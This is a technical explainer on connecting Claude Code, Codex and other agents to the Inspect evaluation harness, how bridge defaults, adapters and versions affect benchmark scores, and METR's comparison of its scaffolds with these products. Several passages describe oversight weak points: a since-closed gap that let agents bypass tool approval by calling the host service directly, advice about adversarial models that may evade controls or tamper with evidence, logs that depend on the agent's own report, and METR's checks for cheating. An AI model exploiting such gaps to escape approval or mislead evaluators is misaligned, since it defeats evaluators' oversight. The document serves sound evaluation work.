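The agent runs inside Inspect's own process. While the block is active, Inspect intercepts the agent's calls through the standard Python libraries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The model name `"inspect"` refers to the model under test.

| | `agent_bridge()` | `sandbox_agent_bridge()` |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | In the Inspect process, on the host | In the sandbox |
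| Language of the agent | Python | Any |
| How Inspect gets the requests | It intercepts calls to Python libraries | Through a proxy in the sandbox |
| Models the agent can call | Any that Inspect can reach | Only those the researcher chose |
| Access to the host's files and network | Yes | No, apart from tools the researcher grants |

The simpler bridge suits an agent that answers questions with a search tool, as the agents in UK AISI's examples for all three frameworks do. The researcher doesn't have to build a container, and the agent can use Python objects already in the researcher's program.

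`agent_bridge()` is a poor fit for the capture-the-flag task because the model's shell commands would run on the researcher's machine. UK AISI says not to use it with an adversarial model, meaning one that may try to get around controls or tamper with evidence. One of UK AISI's examples is a model without safeguards in a cybersecurity test. Researchers can still use a framework agent in such a test by installing it in a container and connecting it through the sandbox bridge, but UK AISI suggests stronger isolation than a default Docker container, such as a virtual machine.

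### Tools that run on the host

An agent in the sandbox may need a tool that can't run there, such as one that queries a private database. Inspect can offer it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent list another program's tools, with their descriptions and parameters, and call them. Claude Code and Codex already support MCP, so they can use these "bridged tools" without modification.

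Suppose the researcher passes a tool called `search_database()` to `claude_code()` in the `bridged_tools` option. The bridge starts a service on the host that can run the tool and writes a small MCP server script into the sandbox. Claude Code lists the script's tools and makes the search tool available to the model alongside Claude Code's built-in tools. When the model outputs a call to `search_database()`, Claude Code calls the script, the script forwards the call to the host, and Inspect runs the search there. The result returns by the same route.

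Other programs in the sandbox can use that route too. A shell script could call the search tool thousands of times without the model proposing any of the calls. The bridge therefore runs a tool only for calls that the model proposed, and only once per proposal. It can enforce this because every reply from the model passes through it on the way to the agent. If the model proposes a search for "admin accounts", the bridge allows one search with those arguments and denies any other call, including a repeat.

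The rule can also block legitimate calls. If the connection fails after the search has run, an agent that retries gets an error, and the model has to propose the search again.

Codex has a more serious problem. For most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a short JavaScript program that calls MCP tools as it runs, instead of offering the model each tool individually. The model has proposed only the call that runs the program, so the bridge denies every bridged call the program makes. Inspect logs advice about this but doesn't stop the run. A study that gave Claude Code and Codex the same bridged tool with default settings could therefore compare an agent that could use the tool with one that couldn't.

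Setting `require_proposal=False` for the tools Codex uses fixes this. The bridge then runs any call it receives, and approval rules cover the JavaScript program but not the individual calls it makes. This is probably acceptable for a harmless search tool, but it removes a safeguard for tools that can change data on the host.

Agents also rename MCP tools. If the researcher had named the server `host_tools`, Claude Code would call the search tool `mcp__host_tools__search_database` and OpenCode would call it `host_tools_search_database`. The bridge therefore matches a proposal to a tool by the tool's description, which agents normally pass on unchanged. If two bridged tools have the same description, a proposal for either allows one execution of each, so each tool should have a unique description.

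The rule changed several times in September 2026:

- **2 September (0.3.262).** Inspect closed a gap that had let agents avoid approval by calling the host service directly. It now denied unapproved calls.
- **17 September (0.3.265).** That fix had also blocked legitimate calls when an agent had renamed the tool. As a stopgap, Inspect ran bridged tools whether or not the model had proposed the call.
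- **25 September (0.3.269).** Inspect restored the requirement for a proposal, applied it even to runs without approval rules, and added the option to switch it off.

With the same task and the same version of Codex, calls to bridged tools might have worked on 20 September and all been denied a week later.

### Inspect SWE and its options

A researcher can connect any command-line agent to Inspect by hand, using a few lines of Python and a container with the agent installed. The Inspect SWE package provides ready-made connections for several well-known agents. Meridian Labs (2026) added Claude Code and Codex in September 2025, Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent (a small open-source scaffold) in February 2026, and OpenCode in May 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has used the package to run Claude Code and Codex.

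The solver can also be set from the command line, so a researcher can run an existing task in Claude Code without editing its file:

```
inspect eval ctf.py --solver inspect_swe/claude_code
```

Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* gives the same kind of command for that scaffold. The options differ a little between agents. The main ones for `claude_code()` are:

| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| `system_prompt` | Adds text to the agent's own system prompt |
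| `skills` | Adds skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work |
| `mcp_servers` | Connects other MCP servers, for example one installed in the sandbox |
| `bridged_tools` | Offers Inspect tools that run on the host |
| `disallowed_tools` | Turns off some of the agent's own tools |
| `attempts` | Allows several scored attempts |
| `retry_refusals` | Sets how often to retry after a refusal |
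| `version` | Chooses the version of the agent |

`system_prompt` adds to the built-in prompt instead of replacing it. Giving the same text to `claude_code()` and `codex_cli()` therefore makes only a small part of their instructions the same, because each product keeps its own built-in prompt.

`disallowed_tools` matters most for web search. Most Inspect SWE agents can search the web by default, and the search runs on the model provider's servers, so cutting off the sandbox's network doesn't stop it. In the capture-the-flag task, the model might use web search to find a published solution. The researcher has to turn the tool off by name, which is `WebSearch` in Claude Code and `web_search` in Codex.

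The defaults for refusals also differ. `claude_code()` retries up to three times, whereas Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* describes retries as opt-in. As with `react()` and `deepagent()`, a fair comparison needs the same retry limit for both.

The `centaur` option gives the task to a person and makes Claude Code available as an assistant, so the score measures their combined performance rather than the agent's alone.

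### Which version runs

The `version` option accepts an exact version number or a keyword. With `"sandbox"`, Inspect SWE uses the copy already in the sandbox and raises an error if there is none. With `"latest"`, it downloads the newest release. Claude Code also accepts `"stable"`, which selects the current stable release. The default, `"auto"`, uses the copy in the sandbox if there is one and otherwise downloads the stable release of Claude Code or the latest release of Codex.

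This default is convenient for trying things out but risky for a study. Two researchers who run identical code may get different versions of Claude Code if they run it a month apart, or even on the same day if one has an old copy in the container. The tidyverse developers, who maintain a family of R packages, offer the same two agents in their evaluation package vitals and advise specifying an exact version for reproducibility.

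A researcher working without an internet connection can install the agent in the container or download it beforehand into a cache on the host. The cache keeps only the five most recently downloaded versions, so someone comparing six versions of Claude Code would lose the first one downloaded.

Fixing the agent's version still leaves two other pieces of software that can change. Inspect SWE had about 70 releases between 30 August 2025 and 19 November 2026, going by the release list in Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026). The latest of them requires version 0.3.291 or later of Inspect, so updating one package can force an update of the other. The changelogs of both record changes that could affect a score:

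| Date | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Inspect SWE 0.2.20 | Held Codex at version 0.44.0, because later versions had a file-editing tool, `apply_patch`, that Inspect couldn't yet handle |
| 16 October 2025 | Inspect SWE 0.2.22 | Returned to the latest Codex, with `apply_patch` |
| 5 December 2025 | Inspect SWE 0.2.28 | Gave Codex the GPT-5.1 system prompt by default, with guidance on a planning tool |
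| 31 January 2026 | Inspect SWE 0.2.32 | Held Claude Code at 2.1.3 under `"auto"` to avoid a compaction bug, until 10 February |
| 18 March 2026 | Inspect SWE 0.2.44 | Made Claude Code retry refusals and crashes up to three times by default |
| 6 June 2026 | Inspect 0.3.236 | Stopped passing on the agent's own generation settings, such as temperature |
| 9 August 2026 | Inspect 0.3.255 | Withheld web search by the model provider unless the evaluation grants it |
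| 6 October 2026 | Inspect 0.3.277 | Began shortening long results from bridged tools, by default to 16 kilobytes |

None of these entries includes a measured effect on scores. The October 2025 change to Codex seems the most likely to have affected them, because it altered how the model could edit files, and some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested depended on file tools. But Codex could still edit files through the shell. The March 2026 change would matter only in runs with a refusal or a crash.

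The documentation can also differ from the software. *Codex CLI* lists `gpt-5-codex` as the default for `model_config`, the option that determines the system prompt, but according to the changelog, the GPT-5.1 prompt has been the default since December 2025. Researchers can check which prompt the model received in Inspect's log of the first model call. Anyone repeating the run would need the version numbers of Inspect, Inspect SWE and the agent.

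## What changes when an outside agent is connected to a harness

Claude Code run through Inspect's bridge is close to the product people use, but not identical to it. The program in the sandbox is the one Anthropic distributes, but the bridge changes some of its requests before they reach the model, and Inspect SWE starts the program with settings that many customers don't use.

Researchers can undo most of these changes. Their effect on scores is unclear because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same agent with and without a bridge. But there is evidence that a badly made connection between an agent and a benchmark can make the agent lose most of its score.

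### The bridge's defaults

A scaffold usually sends settings with each request, such as the temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort. By default, Inspect drops these settings and uses the values in its own configuration, or the provider's defaults if the researcher has set none. UK AISI's reason is that the agent's settings are meant for the model named in the agent's configuration, which may not be the model that answers. For example, a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply might suit a model that answers straight away, but a reasoning model could use all 1,000 before it reached the answer.

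Inspect still forwards the system prompt, the tools, the required response format and a few other parts of the request that express what the agent is trying to do.

This default helps when comparing scaffolds, because the researcher can set the reasoning effort once and know that it applies to all of them. It could be misleading in a test of Claude Code as a product. If a customer's copy is set to high effort and the researcher leaves the setting blank, the bridged copy runs at the provider's default effort instead.

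The size of the effect probably varies. Liu and Han went further and turned reasoning off completely for one small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 45 hard software tasks, with two runs per setting, the model's score fell 11 points in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold but rose 2 points in Claude Code, a gain well within the noise.

The **model names** that the agent requests may not match the models that respond. The agent can reach only the models that the researcher chose, so by default the model under test also does Claude Code's background work. That work may therefore be better and more expensive than it is in the product. The log keeps the name that the agent requested, so a researcher can find out which calls would have gone to another model.

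The bridge also withholds the model provider's web search, web page fetching and code execution tools, and ignores remote MCP servers that the agent names, because all of these bypass the sandbox's network restrictions. Inspect logs a warning when it withholds a tool, so researchers can tell whether the tool was missing or the model chose not to use it.

Since most Inspect SWE agents grant web search, `claude_code()` can normally search while an agent that a researcher connects by hand can't.

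Agents with web access can look up the answers to public benchmarks. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Each request also carries **headers**, short labels that can change how the provider handles it. The bridge drops nearly all of them because a header can alter the billing, limits or behaviour of requests made with the researcher's account. One header, `anthropic-beta`, turns on features that Anthropic is still testing. UK AISI gives the example of a context-management feature, which could affect long runs. Researchers can allow particular values of a header, but this may not be enough for Claude Code. In January 2026, Meridian Labs added a variable to Inspect SWE that turns off experimental betas in Claude Code itself.

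The table sets out the main differences.

| Agent outside the evaluation harness | Default with the sandbox bridge | How to restore the original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own temperature, reply length and reasoning effort | Inspect's settings or the provider's defaults apply | `forward_generation_config=True` |
| Sends background calls to a smaller model | The model under test answers them | `haiku_model` in `claude_code()`, or `model_aliases` in the bridge |
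| Can use the provider's web search | Withheld, but most Inspect SWE agents grant it | `web_search=True` |
| Can use the provider's code execution | Withheld | `code_execution=True` |
| Can connect to remote MCP servers | Withheld | `client_mcp_servers=True` |
| Sends headers that can turn on beta features | Dropped, apart from one about compression | List the header and its allowed values in `forward_client_headers` |
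| Chooses the service tier and whether the provider stores replies | Inspect's configuration decides | Set the same values in Inspect |
| Codex calls MCP tools from programs the model writes | The bridge denies those calls to host tools | `require_proposal=False` for each set of host tools |

Most of these options belong to `sandbox_agent_bridge()`, which `claude_code()` calls internally. A researcher who uses `claude_code()` should check which of them the installed version of Inspect SWE accepts. Even with `forward_generation_config=True`, any value set in Inspect overrides the agent's.

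The simpler bridge for Python agents, `agent_bridge()`, treats temperature and similar settings the same way. It doesn't withhold web tools, since an agent running on the host can already use the host's network.

### Differences that come from Inspect SWE

Customers often work with Claude Code interactively, answering its questions, approving or refusing some of its actions and correcting its mistakes. Inspect SWE runs it unattended, with permission prompts turned off. An approval rule that asks a person to review each command restores a little of this interaction, but a benchmark score still doesn't measure how well the agent works with someone who can step in.

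Some of the changes, such as the automatic restarts after a crash, probably help the agent. Meridian Labs also raised Codex's time limit for streamed OpenAI replies from 5 minutes to 60, so a slow reply that would fail for a customer could succeed in a test. However, Meridian Labs says Inspect's usual token and time limits apply to these agents, so Inspect may stop a run that a customer would have let continue.

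The version of Inspect also matters, because most of the bridge's defaults are recent. Generation settings and web search changed in June and August 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, the current treatment of unknown model names also dates from 6 October, and the option to forward beta headers from 15 October. A May study of Claude Code in Inspect could have tested a noticeably different agent from a November study, even if both used the same version of Claude Code.

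### What the log can show

The log directly records every model call, including calls by subagents, and every call to a bridged tool, even one that Inspect denied.

By contrast, Inspect records the use of the agent's own tools only through the messages between the agent and the model. If the model calls a Claude Code tool to run a test suite, Inspect logs the call as part of the model's reply. Claude Code then runs the tests in the sandbox and includes the output in its next request to the model, which is when Inspect first receives it. If Claude Code keeps only the last 200 lines, the log contains only those lines. It has no separate record of the full output or of whether the tests ran.

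When an outside agent is connected, the record of tool use comes from the agent itself. This is mostly an inconvenience with an ordinary model and a well-tested scaffold, but it is more serious when the model may try to mislead its evaluators. UK AISI recommends a native agent such as `react()` for anyone who needs a reliable record of tool calls, because Inspect runs that agent's tools and logs the results directly.

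The gap also affects simple statistics. If Claude Code runs 60 shell commands and makes one search with a bridged database tool, Inspect records one tool event. The same work in `react()` would produce 61. To compare the two agents, a researcher would have to count the tool calls in the model's replies instead. That count is still too low for Codex when one program makes several calls.

A scorer can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking the result instead of the agent's report. On a coding benchmark, for example, the harness can run the tests again after the agent finishes. That gives better evidence about whether the fix works, but not about how the agent arrived at it.

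### Translating between API formats

When another company's model answers a vendor scaffold's requests, the bridge also has to translate them. EvalScope, another evaluation harness, has a bridge that does this. Its *External Agent Bridge Mode* gives an example in which Claude Code solves school maths problems with Alibaba's model qwen-plus. Claude Code writes requests in Anthropic's Messages format, and EvalScope translates them into OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which the address used for qwen-plus accepts. EvalScope also translates requests from Codex, which uses OpenAI's newer Responses format, into Chat Completions.

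The two formats in the Claude Code example arrange the same conversation differently:

| Part of the conversation | Anthropic Messages | Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A separate field, which can hold several blocks of text | A message in the conversation |
| The model's request to use a tool | A block inside its reply | An entry in a separate list attached to the reply |
| The tool's output | A block inside the next user message | A message of its own |

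When Claude Code sends a request, the bridge moves the system prompt into the conversation, rewrites the tool descriptions and passes everything to qwen-plus. If the model replies with a tool call, the bridge turns the call into an Anthropic block, and Claude Code runs it as if it had come from Claude. The bridge then converts the tool's output the same way and passes it to qwen-plus.

Small details can break the connection between an agent and a harness. An agent uses each tool call's identifier to match an output to the call that produced it. When a Mistral model leaves the identifiers out, Mistral's service labels every such call "null", and the agent can't tell them apart. Inspect's bridge therefore gives later calls new identifiers before the agent receives them.

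The UK AI Security Institute's changelog lists several translation faults that it fixed in September 2026 alone:

- **2 September.** Requests in Anthropic's format could lose some of their instructions, because the bridge didn't keep the blocks of the system prompt separate and the API silently discarded some of them.
- **3 September.** When a reply in the Chat Completions format hit its length limit, the bridge reported it as finished. An agent that normally asks the model to continue a cut-off reply would have had no reason to do so.
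- **16 September.** Agents that use the Responses format could stall after the model's first tool call.

A researcher would probably notice the last of these, since the runs would be suspiciously short. Missing instructions are harder to spot because the model would keep working, perhaps a little worse, and the lower score would look like an ordinary result.

Sometimes the agent doesn't use the bridge. If someone has logged in to Claude Code on the same machine, the program can find the stored login and contact Anthropic directly instead of using the address EvalScope gave it. The run may finish normally, but the score would be for a Claude model, not qwen-plus. The warning sign is a trace with no model calls. EvalScope avoids the problem by giving Claude Code a new, empty home directory, but the problem can return if a researcher chooses a different directory.

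Even when the translation is correct, the model may not suit the scaffold. Claude Code's prompts and tools were presumably tuned for Claude, and qwen-plus receives them with only the format changed. A low score could reflect a weak model, a poor fit between the model and the scaffold, or a translation error. Checking the first few logged requests can rule out the most obvious translation errors.

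### How much an adapter can matter

The bridge handles the agent's model calls. An agent also needs an adapter, the code that gives it a benchmark's tasks and collects its answers. The clearest evidence that the connection affects scores comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of 350 real software issues in eight programming languages. It tests general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which people can use through messaging apps.

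OpenClaw, using the model GLM 5.1, ran three times through each of two adapters. The bare adapter put OpenClaw in the benchmark's container and sent it the task. The model had to write its fix as a patch, a text file that lists every changed line in a strict format. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software generated the patch from those edits.

| OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 | Bare adapter | Full adapter |
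|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 19.3% | 71.2% |
| Patches that could not be applied | 69.1% | Under 1.5% |

The model could often fix the issue but not write a valid patch. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end could make the whole patch unusable.

Invalid patches probably explain most of the 52-point difference. With the bare adapter, 30.9% of patches could be applied and 19.3% of all attempts solved the issue, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If 98.5% had been usable and the same share had been correct, the score would have been about 62%, which accounts for 42 of the 52 points. The other 10 may have come from the model working better when it could edit files directly. This split is rough because short, easy fixes are probably also the easiest to write as valid patches.

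Liu and Han give the two scores as 19.1% and 73.4%. They were probably citing an earlier version of the study, since they say it compares five scaffolds and the current version compares seven. The conclusion is the same with either pair of scores.

Zheng and colleagues then used full adapters to compare the seven scaffolds across three models. Every scaffold got the same task prompt and an hour per task, with no internet access except to reach the model, but each kept its own system prompt, tools and stopping rules. The table leaves out the seventh scaffold, Meta-Harness, because an automatic process had improved it using the same tasks the study scored it on.

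| Issues solved (%), mean of three runs | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

With GLM 5.1, the best and worst scaffolds were about 10 points apart. Changing OpenClaw's adapter made five times as much difference. If the study had used the bare adapter for OpenClaw and full adapters for the rest, OpenClaw would have come last by more than 40 points, and readers might have concluded it was a very poor scaffold for programming.

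The effect of the scaffold also clearly depended on the model. GenericAgent scored 10 points below the best scaffold with GLM 5.1 but 24 points below it with Qwen. The models still ranked in the same order in every scaffold, with DeepSeek's first and Qwen's last. DeepSeek's own scaffold ranked fourth of the six with all three models, so DeepSeek's model got no obvious advantage from being paired with it.

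The shared rules make this a fairer comparison than most, but each scaffold still needed some of its own adapter code. The test of bare and full adapters covered only OpenClaw, so it can't rule out smaller faults in the other scaffolds' adapters. GenericAgent's 38.5% with Qwen may reflect a real weakness of that pairing, or it may be partly due to how Zheng and colleagues connected the two.

The contents of the sandbox can also affect scores. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the containers still held later versions of the code, including the official fixes. They removed those versions and reran eight models in OpenClaw on the 300 tasks from the affected benchmark, once per model. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. A 2-point drop in one run could easily be noise, but none of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup, which would be unlikely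 if the cleanup had made no difference.

### The same agent inside and outside a bridge

None of this measures the effect of a well-made bridge. A direct test would run the same version of Claude Code, with the same Claude model, on the same tasks twice: first connected to Anthropic as a customer's copy would be, then through Inspect. No published study seems to have run this test.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and Han. In their study, Claude Code reached models from companies other than Anthropic through a compatibility layer. To check whether the layer had reduced Claude Code's performance, they also ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's native interface, which needs no layer. The table compares Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on the larger of their two sets of software tasks.

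| Model | Connection for Claude Code | Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Compatibility layer | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Compatibility layer | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compatibility layer | +1.6 | 0.0 to +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Native interface | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 |

The layer probably didn't hurt Claude Code's performance seriously, since Claude Code didn't fall well behind with the first three models. It may have hurt it slightly. Claude Code trailed by an average of 0.5 points through the layer, compared with a lead of about 2 points through the native interface. But that difference may instead arise because Claude Code suits Claude better than it suits Qwen or DeepSeek. All of these runs also took place inside Harbor, another evaluation harness, so even the native runs don't show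 how Claude Code performs outside a harness.

Some evidence suggests that going through an intermediary can cause problems that a direct connection avoids. The compaction bug that led Meridian Labs to hold back Claude Code's version in January 2026 occurred when the program ran through a gateway, a server that relays requests to the model much as the bridge does. Customers who connected directly to Anthropic may never have encountered it. The changelog doesn't record whether the bug lowered any scores.

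A direct test would be fairly simple. The researcher could use the same container for both conditions and change only the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. The direct runs would need an API key in the sandbox and a network connection limited to Anthropic's servers. With typical noise on SWE-bench Verified, five runs of all 500 tasks in each condition would be enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. Those 5,000 attempts would be expensive, but a fault as large as the one in OpenClaw's bare adapter would show up within a few dozen tasks. If the results differed, the researcher could look for the cause by restoring the agent's original settings one at a time, starting with reasoning effort.

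## METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex

The evaluator METR has used Inspect to compare Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. Most of its published results came from two general-purpose scaffolds, and some readers suspected that the models would do better in Claude Code and Codex, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into them. In February 2026, METR's Nikola Jurkovic published a test of this, *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, in which neither product clearly beat METR's scaffolds.

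An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates it by running the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitting a logistic curve to its success rate at different task lengths.

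GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 spends on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, calculates it for each agent but plots it against the release date of the model alone. If a newer model also gets a better scaffold, both gains appear on the graph as progress in models.

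### The four scaffolds

METR's ReAct scaffold is the plain loop described earlier. Triframe, METR's other main scaffold, makes several model calls before each action. An advisor first suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

In the capture-the-flag task, one actor might propose listing a directory, another searching every file for the word "flag", and a third checking which programs are running. Only one of these commands would run in the sandbox. Generating several proposals uses more tokens per step, but it gives the agent a chance to reject a bad command before running it.

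Codex is closer to ReAct, with a simple loop and a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products' prompts are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, whereas METR says it hasn't optimised ReAct or Triframe for any one model family. Triframe may be slightly less neutral than ReAct because METR first developed it for OpenAI's o1-preview, though METR considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

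### How METR ran the test

METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Jurkovic measured them for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using the Inspect SWE agents with two main changes: messages that told the agent how much of its token budget it had used, and retries for model requests that timed out.

Jurkovic then looked for tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold, and read their transcripts for signs of a technical fault. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so Jurkovic re-scored those runs.

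This search could find faults that hurt Claude Code or Codex but not faults that hurt ReAct or Triframe, so any resulting bias would favour the products. That makes the finding that they didn't outperform METR's scaffolds a little more convincing. But METR presumably had more practice running its own scaffolds, and Jurkovic describes the connections to the products as still "rough around the edges". The note also gives no version numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Claude Code's January 2026 compaction bug affected the results.

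METR also checked the runs for cheating, first with a language model and then by hand. How it scores cheating can change the estimated time horizon substantially. In its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success, a 42% increase with the same model and scaffold.

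### What 50.7% and 14.5% mean

METR reports the results as shares of bootstrap samples:

| Model | Comparison | Samples in which the product had the longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code against ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex against Triframe | 14.5% |

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. In its simplest form, a researcher draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates both horizons, notes which is longer, and repeats this many times.

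A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR reported that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A suite with a few more tasks of the kind it always completed would have given it a noticeably longer horizon.

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples, which is almost exactly even, so the data provide no reason to prefer either scaffold. With GPT-5, Triframe came out ahead in about 85% of samples. This somewhat favors Triframe but doesn't meet the usual 5% significance standard, which would require one scaffold to win about 97.5% of samples.

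Neither percentage measures how much the scaffolds differ. A result of 50.7% could come from two precisely measured, nearly equal horizons, or from two rough estimates that leave a real chance that either scaffold is much better.

METR's time-horizon estimates are fairly rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 on either side of the estimate. If two such estimates had independent errors, one horizon would have to be about three times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The real threshold is lower, because both scaffolds attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set would shorten both horizons, but the bootstrap shares aren't enough to calculate how much lower.

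Smaller differences would still matter. METR compares new models with two estimates of the long-run trend, in which horizons double every 7 months or every 4 months. On those trends, a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by half would equal two to four months of progress. The February test might well have missed an effect of that size. To show that two scaffolds are nearly equal, METR would have had to choose a margin, such as 20%, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lay inside it.

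METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably doesn't for other recent ones. The claim about these two models seems well supported, since the test would almost certainly have detected it if Claude Code had tripled the time horizon of Opus 4.5.

### Token budgets

Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Equal budgets may not make the comparison fair, because scaffolds use tokens at different rates. If Claude Code needs more tokens than ReAct to do the same work, the shared limit could cut off more Claude Code runs.

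To check this, Jurkovic plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. A curve that levels off well before the limit suggests that more tokens wouldn't help. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code didn't level off as clearly as Jurkovic wanted, so METR measured its horizon again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary result barely changed, so the token budget is unlikely to explain why Claude Code failed to beat ReAct.

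In the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, some scores rose just before the token limit because the model received a reminder to submit its answer. A late rise in these curves may therefore reflect the reminder rather than useful work with the last tokens.

Token counts are also a poor measure of effort across scaffolds. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an API that couldn't return several alternative replies to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR therefore raised the budget to 32 million tokens, although the gains beyond 5 million were modest. With a tight budget, the same scaffold could have scored lower because of the API.

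### An agent without a user

At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report to a user, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git," although no user was there to reply. Jurkovic suggests that the lack of a user may have put the model in a situation unlike the ones it was trained for.

Opus 4.5 made different mistakes in Claude Code. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. Jurkovic guesses that the model tends not to reopen items it has already ticked off. UK AISI has similarly warned that some models fixate on updating their to-do lists.

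Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. A scaffold like Triframe might have prevented this, since a rater could have rejected the script before it ran.

These are impressions from reading transcripts, without counts, and METR doesn't report how often the same models made similar mistakes in ReAct or Triframe. But they fit METR's explanation of the result, which is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. A programmer could ask for another attempt after the poor solution, or accept GPT-5's offer, but METR's tasks allow neither. The tasks also probably differ from the work the companies tuned their products for.

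The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the products should gain more than METR's scaffolds from having a person available, but the experiment had no condition with a person. Codex's result may have a simpler explanation, since Codex is so similar to ReAct that a large difference in performance would be surprising anyway. Jurkovic also thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at these tasks.

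### Different baselines for the two models

METR compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold, and Codex with its own Triframe scaffold. It also had preliminary results for the other pairings of models and METR scaffolds.

| | ReAct | Triframe | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Main result | Preliminary: worse than ReAct | No clear difference from ReAct | No result |
| GPT-5 | Preliminary: worse than Triframe | Main result | No result | Leans worse than Triframe |

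METR therefore compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. This design is sensible for checking whether METR underestimates models, because the score that matters is the best one METR can get. But the comparison doesn't show that Codex is worse than a simple loop like ReAct. GPT-5 also did worse in ReAct than in Triframe, so Codex and ReAct might perform equally well.

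The preliminary results also suggest that which of METR's two scaffolds performs better depends on the model. If these results hold up, they are evidence against concluding from the February test that scaffolds hardly matter, and neither scaffold would be a neutral choice for comparing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5. The February test can't show whether Claude Code and Codex interact with models in the same way, because neither product was run with both models.

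The comparison also leaves out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made specifically for Codex. Jurkovic used the ordinary GPT-5 to make the comparison with Triframe more direct, and concedes that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex, though probably not enough to more than double the horizon.

An earlier test gives some reason to doubt that a specialised model would have changed the result. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also a Codex model, yet METR estimated its horizon at under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the main one. However, METR couldn't run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, and the large gap between Codex and the main scaffold could partly reflect a poor connection between Codex and the harness.

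METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI reviewed and approved the report before publication. In smaller experiments, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had likewise shown no major improvement over METR's scaffolds.

### METR's practice since the test

METR now considers Claude Code and Codex, alongside scaffolds such as ReAct and Triframe, for its main measurements. It says it first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

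Using a separate test set keeps luck on the development set from raising a scaffold's final score. But a small development set may not distinguish between scaffolds with close scores, so the choice can still be wrong. Different models can also get different scaffolds, so the results are closer to each model's best performance than to a comparison under equal conditions.

Jurkovic expected METR to keep measuring the difference as new models came out. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, has no later comparison in entries up to 16 November 2026, but METR sometimes puts such checks in its reports on individual models.

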